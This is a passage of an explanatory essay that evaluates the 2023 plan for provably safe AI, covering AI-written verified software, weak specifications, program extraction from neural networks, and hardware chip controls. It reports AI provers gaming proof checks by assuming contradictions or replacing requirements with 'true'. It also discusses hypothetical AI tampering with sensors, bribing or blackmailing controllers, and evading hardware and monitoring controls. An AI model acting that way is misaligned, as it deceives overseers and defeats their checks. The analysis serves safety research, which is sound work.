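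Some of the new proofs solve problems that mathematicians had not. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a Google DeepMind system solved without human help. It also lists an OpenAI result about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns have to appear in it.

These results are strong evidence for one part of the 2023 argument, that AI can find long proofs people had failed to find and that people can check them without trusting the AI. They are weaker evidence that AI can verify an operating system. A theorem can usually be stated in a few lines, mathematicians agree on what it means, and Lean's mathematical library already contains most of the concepts it uses. Large software has thousands of requirements, and its proofs rely on definitions that exist only in that project. *Towards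 Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026), a paper on AI-written proofs for seL4, describes how much each proof depends on the project's own definitions and earlier lemmas.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 500 Lean proofs from real software projects. Systems tuned for mathematics did poorly, and success depended strongly on how much of the surrounding project a proof relied on. That weakness may not last, since by May the company Logical Intelligence had claimed in a press release that its own system scored 94 per cent on the benchmark.

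Unlike a theorem, software also keeps changing after it is verified. *KVerus* (2026) reports that verifying real Rust projects remains labour-intensive partly because people must maintain the proofs as the code and the verifier change. seL4's developers had the same problem. AI should reduce this work, and one example suggests by how much. A project used AI to help verify the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which controls how programs share access to data, in 27 working days. Lean FRO (2026) gives an estimate of five to six months without AI.

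The best test of whole systems so far is *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 43 real software projects for Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An AI agent had 90 minutes per project to write the missing code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43. Claude Opus 4.8 came next with 8, although it was often still writing proofs when the time ran out.

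GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43 projects and proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications. The first figure matters more for security, because a single unproved specification may hide the flaw that an attacker needs. Projects had 63 specifications on average. If each specification had an independent 87.3 per cent chance of being proved, GPT-5.5 would complete a project of that size about once in 5,000 attempts ($0.873^{63} \approx 0.0002$). It completed far more than that because its failures clustered in certain projects, where many specifications depended on the same few invariants, which it never found. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects still had more than ten unproved specifications.

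In the completed projects, lemmas that the agents wrote themselves made up nearly three-quarters of the proof text, and nearly every project reused some of them across several specifications. Agents were much less likely to succeed when one lemma depended on another. In the runs that Ye and colleagues compared, agents that also had to write the code proved 83.9 per cent of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 50.6 per cent of those that needed a chain of four or more.

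Freedom to choose the code sometimes helped. In five runs, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one, and proved all 250 specifications instead of the 201 it could prove about the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's advice to create the code and the proof together, but is weak evidence against their hope that verified code would run at least as fast. Vero also leaves out most software in which several processes run at once, which is common in large systems and hard to verify.

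### Specifications that let mistakes through

A program can pass a proof checker even if its specification isn't worth meeting. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would pass, like the sorting program that always returned an empty list. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that reports of "verified" code should also assess what was proved.

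They repeated a published method for writing verified programs, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs on a standard set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no postcondition (a stated requirement about the result). The method gave Dafny examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumed that the programs would match them instead of proving it. Dafny did prove other things, such as that the programs would stop, but not that their answers were right. Only 1.9 per cent had a requirement linked to a separate specification. Some of the others could have had an adequate requirement written in the program itself, so the 94.7 per cent figure is more informative.

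Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects programs that have no such link. Even so, 11.5 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another. These are only rough measures of how often specifications are wrong, because a faulty test or translation could make a correct program fail, and the tests could miss the errors in a wrong one.

The vericoding benchmark has similar problems. Bursuc and colleagues found that, in random samples of the successful solutions, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. About a quarter of the successes therefore solved a different problem from the one intended. The samples were small, with five solutions for each language and source, so the true rates could be quite different.

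A specification can be both too weak and too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a program that should swap the case of a letter and leave any other character unchanged. An AI system wrote a specification for it that the verifier accepted. The specification was too weak because it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into "A" would pass. It was too strict because it excluded inputs such as "+", so the proof did not cover them.

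AI-written specifications may also copy a program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) asked models to write specifications for faulty programs. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the original requirements for only about a quarter of the programs. In some of the other cases, the verifier would have accepted the faulty program. In most of these cases (82 per cent with GPT-5.5), the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, rather than simply writing one that was too weak. These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's decision to leave the specification to people, or at least to have it written by someone who has not seen the code.

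Ye and colleagues reviewed Vero's specifications by hand, then had AI agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to meet or that the supplied code violated it. The agents found several errors that the human reviewers had missed. This check is useful for finding contradictions, but it will not catch a specification that is too weak, since such a specification is easy to meet. Testing whether the specification accepts wrong answers can help, but someone has to think of those answers first.

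An AI system may also try to avoid doing the proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to block models from assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and from replacing a requirement with the word "true". Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete in Vero, 14 per cent were rejected because the grader classified the attempts as cheating. The grader looks for such tricks using fixed rules and another language model. People therefore have to trust more than a short proof checker, although a rule that prevents the prover from changing the specification removes the simplest ways to cheat.

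### Verifying Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation's largest project is an attempt to verify Signal, which more than 100 million people use to send encrypted messages. In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said "we're verifying the Signal project" and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app, but the project was far from finished. On 21 April 2026, Signal, the foundation and Lean FRO announced it as a new public project called Signal Shot. In *Software Verification in Lean*, Bhargavan (2026) called it a challenge to the community. In June, Lean FRO still described it as a "moonshot". The firm Runtime Verification plans to take part, according to its *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

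The announced goal covers the Signal protocol, which is the set of rules devices use to agree on secret keys and encrypt messages, and the Rust code that carries it out. The most visible work so far concerns a smaller piece, a Rust library called curve25519-dalek that performs some of the arithmetic behind the encryption. In his 2026 slides, Tegmark showed a map of how the library's functions depend on one another and which are verified. The goal does not mention the rest of the app, such as the screens on which people read their messages, or the phone's operating system, so "formally verified messaging app" would be too broad a description even if the project succeeded.

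A verified protocol would still protect people from serious flaws, including coding mistakes that an attacker could exploit remotely. But it couldn't stop spyware on a phone from reading messages after Signal has decrypted them. The protocol's encryption would also rest on unproved mathematical assumptions, as digital signatures do.

The project also relies on Aeneas, the tool that Ganguly and colleagues used to translate Rust into Lean. A Lean proof covers the translated program, but phones run machine code compiled from the original Rust. Ganguly and colleagues tested their translations by running both versions on the same inputs, and kept a program only if the results matched. Of the 2,356 problems they attempted, 2,045 yielded a program that passed this test and all the earlier stages. This is good evidence that the translations are accurate, but not a proof.

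Problems can also arise when a tool converts a verified program into another language so that people can run it. On one of Vempaty and colleagues' benchmarks, Dafny accepted 9,731 programs, but 209 of them, about 2 per cent, failed when the researchers tried to convert them into Python. A translation that runs but changes what the program does would be more dangerous than these easily noticed failures, and the original proof would not reveal the change.

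## Whether a neural network's knowledge can be turned into verified code

Vericoding starts from a written specification. Many of the tasks that neural networks do best, such as translation, have no full specification, and nobody knows how to write a good program for them by hand. The 2023 plan is to let a network learn such a task and then rewrite what it has learned as ordinary code. If this fails, people must either keep using networks they can prove very little about or do without much of what AI offers.

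### Networks for learning, code for running

The plan depends on Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people need neural networks for learning but not for running what the networks learn. They add that conventional code might be more efficient, since older methods beat networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points.

Any neural network can be rewritten as code by writing out its multiplications and additions in Python, but the program would contain as many unexplained numbers as the network has weights and would be no easier to prove anything about. The plan requires a program whose parts have a purpose, like the second list in the sorting example. Nothing guarantees that every trained network has an equivalent program of this kind.

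In Tegmark and Omohundro's first method for turning a neural network's knowledge into verifiable code, the AI system writes out what it knows, as scientists did with the rules for how objects move under gravity. They fear this may require AGI because humans are the only species that does it fairly well. In the second method, another AI system examines the network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, this system could read every connection and the activity of every neuron.

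In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark was more hopeful about the first route. He said that cats can't code, while people can put a modest fraction of their knowledge into Python. He conjectured that more intelligent neural networks can extract a larger fraction of their knowledge, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting what it knows. As an analogy, he said that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer it.

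Comparing cats with people is weak evidence that more intelligent systems can export a larger share of their knowledge. People also recognise faces without being able to write down how they do it. Even if the share grows, the amount of knowledge left in the network may grow too. If one system can export 20 per cent of 100 units of knowledge and its successor 60 per cent of 1,000, the amount left rises from 80 units to 400. The conjecture also doesn't solve the problem of timing, because the method would work best on systems that are already dangerous.

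### Extracting programs from small networks

The second route has had more direct tests. Tegmark's group tried it on 62 simple tasks, including the binary addition he had described in 2023, as Michaud, Liao and colleagues reported in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Each task turns one or two lists of numbers into another list, for example by keeping a running total. The researchers used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

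1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that makes no mistakes on the test data. For 16 tasks, a hidden state of one number was enough, and the largest had 81.
2. Simplify the weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so the program converts them to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states as the network works, find the clusters they form and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network is now a table that gives the next state for every state and input.
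4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a Python program.

In the addition task, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS found the formulas for ordinary column-by-column addition. Each step uses the two input digits and the old carry. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

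For whole numbers, the third step looks for a common spacing between the hidden states. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the states are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. With the simplification in the second step, the program for adding the last five numbers stored those numbers and added them up, whereas the unsimplified version was full of constants such as 198 and 483.

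MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in all 30 of its failures MIPS could not extract a correct program from a network that had learned the task. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy and the table contained a few wrong entries. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities instead of separate states.

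A task counted as solved if the Python program made no mistakes on the data. Michaud and colleagues proved only the addition program correct for all inputs, and wrote that proof by hand in Dafny. Part of the method would also be hard to scale. To label clusters with $b$ bits, it tries all $(2^b)!$ assignments, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

### Extracting programs from transformers

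Language models are transformers, a type of network in which components called attention heads determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small transformers with up to four layers. The method first translates the network into a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The translation is exact if one part of the network, which rescales its activity, can be replaced by a simpler operation. But it is far too long to read, with 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string.

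Huang and colleagues then remove whatever has little effect on the output and replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations where they can. This reduced the 16 million lines to three, which count how often each character occurs and output the most common one. The code from a one-layer network trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

Success depended on how the network had solved its task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, some networks still worked on the longer inputs, and the method extracted programs from those networks but not from the ones that failed. Another 17 tasks involved rules such as matching brackets. Networks learned to handle longer inputs in 14 of these, and the method succeeded for nine of the 14 and for none of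 the other three. This suggests that a short program can be found when a network has learned a general method, and that many networks have not learned one. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data are so varied, though it might contain simple programs for particular tasks.

Researchers have replaced parts of real language models with code that only approximates them. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to examine which tokens each attention head drew on and write Python programs to reproduce the pattern. For about $150, it produced one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, the largest with about three billion weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three of the models raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next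 token, by an average of as little as 16 per cent.

The programs replace only part of each attention head. They reproduce which tokens the head attends to, but the weights still determine what the model does with the information. Many of the heads that were easiest to replace also contributed little to the model's performance. Hayes and colleagues could delete roughly the first half of the heads in GPT-2 and roughly the first third in TinyLlama, two of the smaller models, with almost the same effect on test scores as replacing them.

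The average match between the best program and the real attention pattern rose with the size of the model, from 69 per cent for GPT-2 to 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for the three-billion-weight Llama. This is what we would expect if Tegmark's conjecture were true, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only three models, none of them very capable, and attention patterns are among the easier parts of a transformer to describe.

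### Proving something about the network itself

Another approach is to keep the network and use an explanation of how it works to shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can prove exactly how accurate one of these networks is by running it on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but this method would be infeasible for a language model.

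The researchers found that the networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy whatever they attend to. If the input contains 50 and 47, for example, 50 gets about 40 times as much attention. The researchers used facts like these to write 102 kinds of proof.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
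| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the network | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because, in these networks, a network that gets certain simpler inputs right must also get more complicated ones right. It takes about four million times less calculation than the first. But a proven minimum for average accuracy would do little to stop an attacker, who needs only one input that the network gets wrong. A proof of 95.3 per cent accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong.

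The shorter proofs give weaker limits because they replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. Each approximation has a small error, and a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose that 100 parts each contribute an error of up to 0.01. If the errors are unrelated and as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and the total will usually be no more than about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. In one calculation by Gross and colleagues, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

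Extra layers make this worse. A later paper from the same line of work, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), limits the error $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$ by

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $\tau_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer could triple a difference, an error at the start could grow more than 500,000-fold over 12 layers. The real growth might be far smaller, but the proof would have to show that.

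Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how a computer could in principle build such proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity of many layers as a list of features. In experiments on small language models that write simple stories, the method gave informative limits within single layers but not for a whole model.

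### Are language models too large to verify?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a very small language model, with a few billion weights, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the weights as exact real numbers to simplify the problem isn't safe either, because computers round. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with $10^{16}$, adding 1 and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{16}$ and then adding 1 gives 1. Hatfield-Dodds said that a proof that ignored rounding would be irrelevant to the real model.

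The latest results mostly support him. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a language model can differ from the parts they stand in for. Their proofs cover single layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and parts of a model with a billion weights, but their tools cannot yet cover all of GPT-2. Joining the layers into one proof requires each layer's proof to cover every output the previous layer could produce, and in one example the range it covered was five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs spanning up to four layers, but only for an artificial transformer.

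Ladner and Althoff also found a problem for the second route, in which one AI system reads another's network. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen indicated danger, but after a slight rewording they indicated workplace culture. An inspector who relied on the features would have stopped the first request and allowed the second. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the 20 strongest features before and after one word was changed to a synonym could overlap by only 27 per cent. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next token after 21 per cent of the one-word changes.

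The objection about size has a good answer, which is that nobody has to verify the weights. The proof concerns the extracted program, and the network never has to run outside the laboratory. The program doesn't have to match the network either. Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90 per cent of random inputs, which would be a poor guarantee about the network. But given a specification for sorting, a proof checker will reject an extracted program that sorts any list wrongly, however the network behaved. A bad extraction would therefore waste effort but not reduce safety.

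This reply depends on having a specification, and translation doesn't have one. Someone might usefully prove that an extracted translator never connects to the internet or reads private files. But people would still have to check the quality of its translations against the network's translations or their own judgement. If the program left out some of the network's knowledge, no proof would reveal the omission.

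Hatfield-Dodds expects the loss to be large. He doesn't think explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using networks for "a residual" of tasks, and someone will have to deal with the risks of doing so. That seems likely for now. Even the AI systems that write verified code are neural networks that nobody has turned into code, although the proof checker makes this much less of a problem.

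He also doubts that extracted tools would remain tools. Someone will ask a capable tool what a robot should do next, send the answer to the robot and repeat the process. The tool then acts as an agent, even if its code meets its specification. Under the 2023 plan, a provable contract in the robot's own hardware would have to prevent any harm.

Some researchers are trying to combine readable code with neural networks. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a readable program replaces one attention mechanism inside a transformer, and an automated solver checks claims about that part for a stated set of inputs. The paper explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes extracting a transformer one block at a time, with a certificate for each block. Work like this could gradually shrink the part of a model that nobody can prove anything about.

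### Heuristic explanations instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that helped fund Gross and colleagues' work, is trying to explain networks without requiring proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, introduced the approach, which uses heuristic arguments. In a heuristic argument, researchers treat two quantities as unrelated until they find a connection between them, then correct their estimate. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong when new information arrives.

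Mathematicians already reason about prime numbers in this way. Near ten billion, about one number in 23 is prime. If a number and the number two above it were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 530 cases. But the two numbers are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to one in 265. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about one in 350, and accounting for larger divisors lowers it to about one in 400. This agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

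For a neural network, the method would estimate the typical case instead of the worst case. In the example of 100 small errors, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, but this method would estimate about 0.1. It would raise that estimate only if someone found that the errors were related. Gross and colleagues suggest this might get around their main obstacle. People also don't have to be able to understand a heuristic argument, so *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that the method could apply to networks whose behaviour has no short explanation in human terms. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that a computer might learn the explanation alongside the network, by the same gradual adjustment that trains the weights, so nobody would have to decode the finished network.

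One use would be to detect when a network gets a good result for an unusual reason, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a network keeps the thermometer reading in a chemical reactor below 150 degrees, normally by cooling the reactor. If it one day got the same reading by tampering with the thermometer, its score would look normal, but the usual explanation would no longer account for the reading. This method has a considerable advantage over formal verification because it wouldn't require a definition of harm, but it would require training in which the good results mostly came about for good reasons.

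Heuristic arguments are least reliable when an attacker is choosing the inputs, which is the situation that worries Tegmark and Omohundro most. Assuming that errors are unrelated is reasonable when nothing is arranging them, but an attacker may search for the rare input on which they all point in the same direction. Anomaly detection might catch such an input, but without the certainty of a proof.

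The research is still mostly theoretical. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the agenda has recently produced many concrete technical problems and some progress on them. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director called the agenda "an ambitious bet". A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that tested the assumptions researchers make when they analyse a model, instead of seeking a universal theory of interpretability. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began.

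## Whether the proofs could be enforced on everyone

Even if researchers could turn every useful network into verified code, someone could still run a system without a proof. A server proved to resist every program would be safe from that system, but nobody can prove the same about a person. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people with malicious intent can run open AI models on any hardware they can get, and that normal political and corporate processes cannot stop them. They propose controlling the hardware. Anyone could still download an open model, but powerful chips would not run it without a proof.

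They compare this to drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic, because governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check. The operating system would keep a record of the proofs it had already checked, to avoid slowing programs down.

The comparison with drugs works less well across borders. A country that bans an unsafe drug protects most of its patients even if another country sells it, but a ban on unproved AI protects people much less if another country allows it, because an AI system can attack computers anywhere. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global standard.

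### Limits that a chip could enforce

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest simpler controls, which wouldn't require anyone to prove that an AI system was safe:

- Programs could have an expiry date, which the chip would check against its own clock.
- Chips could contain a GPS module and work only in permitted places.
- Chips could need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, an idea that the paper credits to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator might issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines.
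- The tokens could expire quickly, so the regulator could shut down every system that depended on them by issuing no more.

The last control involves a trade-off over how long tokens last. If they last an hour, a dangerous system stops within an hour, but so does every hospital system that uses such chips if the regulator's computers fail. Tokens that last a week would keep the hospital systems running while the regulator fixed its computers, but a dangerous system could also keep running for up to a week. The people who issue the tokens would also be a target. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an AI system could persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups who control dangerous things, and that an AI company might capture the government that regulates it.

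For location, an alternative to GPS is to time a reply. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. This guarantee requires hardly any model of the physical world, but it does assume that the key is still inside the chip. Anyone who had copied the key could answer from Singapore while the chip worked somewhere else.

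The key and the proof checker therefore have to be safe from someone with physical access to the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors for changes in temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. A device that detected tampering would erase its keys or destroy part of itself. They acknowledge that an attacker might trigger this response to disable machines.

### How far the hardware has come

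ARIA commissioned a design for hardware of this kind, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would monitor each AI chip and check its work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure that would protect both from tampering. An enclosure that merely showed that someone had opened it would be enough for checking afterwards what the chip had done. The 2023 plan needs a harder kind of protection, which would let people rely on a promise about future use by disabling the chip before an intruder could get round the rules.

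According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), tampering would wipe the chip's private key and could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that a saboteur could not trigger it remotely and would have to reach each enclosure in person.

One rule might limit how much computation a training run uses, and compliance would be much easier to check than the safety of the resulting AI system. But the guarantee processor could run general-purpose programs, so in principle it could run a proof checker too. The parties to a treaty could also change the rules if enough of them agreed, much as they could under one of Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts.

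Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. By their estimates, the most secure version would take longer. Manufacturers might need one to four years to build it into all the leading chip designs, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

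Engineers could add a guarantee processor to existing machines sooner. They could also change a chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs its components, so that the chip needed occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules", recommends working on such a licensing scheme alongside them.

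Firmware changes rely on chips' existing security, and physical attacks have broken the assumptions behind existing secure chips. Petrie and Aarne note that someone with physical access can make some devices run firmware the manufacturer never approved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that nobody has extensively tested anti-tamper techniques on the powerful chips that train AI. These chips produce a lot of heat, which a protective enclosure would have to let out without giving an intruder a way in.

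Tegmark and Omohundro cited Apple's Secure Enclave and similar features in Intel's processors as progress towards the hardware they wanted. A commenter on Dickson's essay observed that such products sell well without any proof of security, because few buyers expect a determined attacker. If the same components controlled who could run powerful AI, they would attract many more such attackers.

### Laws on where chips are

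US lawmakers have pursued the narrower aim of stopping people from smuggling AI chips to China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. The committee's version did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

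That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or just periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a dishonest owner could hide the evidence before predictable inspections.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chipmaker Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which Nvidia did not confirm. Nvidia later gave his account some support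 by announcing that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to track where processors are. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because people can rent computing power over the internet. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, therefore includes measures to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Neither bill would make chips check for a proof before running a program. Better records of where chips are would help with the 2023 plan, but the plan also requires control over what they run, including in countries that don't want to cooperate with the United States.

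### Why people would want unproved AI

How hard the rule is to enforce depends partly on how much people would gain by breaking it. If verified code could do everything a neural network can, as Tegmark and Omohundro expect, honest users would have little reason to break it. But if Hatfield-Dodds is right in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verified code will be "uncompetitive" at what machine learning does best, companies, hospitals and armies will have ordinary reasons to want unproved systems.

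So far the evidence favours him, since researchers have extracted complete programs only from small networks. But the plan need not fail because its systems perform worse, if the rule applies to everyone. A company loses few customers by offering a slightly worse translator if its competitors have to do the same. Drug companies accept expensive trials partly because their competitors must run them too.

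If two countries agreed to use only verified software, each would gain an advantage by secretly running better software that hasn't been verified, and each would suspect the other of doing so. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss such dilemmas and hope that networks of provable contracts can eliminate them by making each participant bear the consequences of any harm it does to others. That might work once the contracts were in place, but the countries would first have to install them, and the same dilemma gives each a reason to delay.

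Tegmark argues that people can get much of what they want from AI without the most powerful neural networks. In his November 2025 talk, he said "controllable tool AI" could do a great deal towards curing cancer, empowering people and reaching the stars, if people took the time to work out how. This is a good reason for humanity as a whole to be patient, but it is less persuasive to a company that fears losing to a rival. Tegmark opened the same talk by saying that companies were racing to build superintelligence.

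### When a tool becomes an agent

Hatfield-Dodds's warning that a "trivial for-loop" (an instruction to repeat a step) turns a tool into an agent also applies to tools whose code is verified. We can write the tool as a function $f$ that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. If $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $g$ describes how the world responds, the loop produces

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, f(s_t)).$$

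A proof about $f$ may cover only one answer at a time. Suppose a tool provably never tells a robot arm to move more than a centimetre in any one answer. After 100 answers, the arm could have moved a metre and hit someone, even though every answer met the specification. To rule this out, an engineer would have to prove something about the whole sequence of answers, as the proof for the chemical reactor did. That requires $g$, a model of the arm's surroundings, with all the difficulties of modelling the physical world.

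Controlling powerful chips wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The loop needs almost no computing power, so it could run on an old laptop that sent queries to a certified tool in a data centre. A provable contract in the robot could still block a dangerous movement. But an agent that worked by sending emails or placing orders wouldn't need a robot, so email and ordering services would need checks too.

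Tegmark's argument for tools therefore depends on preventing people from running the more powerful unproved networks and from doing serious harm by putting the permitted tools in a loop. That harm is easier to prevent with a narrow tool, such as a program that predicts the weather, than with one that can give useful advice on any subject.

### AI outside the protected system

These controls assume that AI systems depend on machines that people have secured. The commenter who imagined an AGI with its own hidden factories concluded that protecting existing infrastructure would be "a partial solution at best".

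Omohundro's end state requires every AI system to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous. To find hidden systems, he suggested large networks of sensors that provably report nothing unless they detect a specified situation. Countries that didn't trust one another might then sign a treaty allowing them on their territory. He said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

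The privacy part of this idea is well suited to proof because it concerns what a device transmits. It would be harder to prove that the sensors would detect an underground factory, because that depends on the physical world and the AI system would be trying to avoid detection. The plan also requires stricter enforcement than drug regulation does. A regulator can save many lives by keeping most unsafe drugs off the market, but a single superintelligent system outside the infrastructure might be enough to defeat the plan.

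In 2024, Omohundro wrote that it would be safest not to create AI at all. Failing that, he would have preferred a long pause, then a few highly regulated government laboratories, and then tight controls on chips and data centres. He thought it was too late for any of these because powerful open models and the computers to run them were already widespread. One of Meta's open models could run on a $90 computer.

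The example shows why old hardware matters, even though a model that small is not the superintelligence he and Tegmark fear. If better software halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after four years, chips sold before enforcement began could do what once took 16 times as many. They might no longer be able to train the most advanced AI, but they could still run systems more capable than any that existed when people bought them.

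Omohundro recommends having plans ready for the first serious AI attack. This would save only part of the time, because factories would still have to make the new chips and companies would still have to install them. If manufacturers waited for such an attack before starting, and Petrie and Aarne's estimates are right, replacing the old hardware with the most secure kind would take at least another 3.7 years.

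## How the 2025 paper calculates the chance that oversight succeeds

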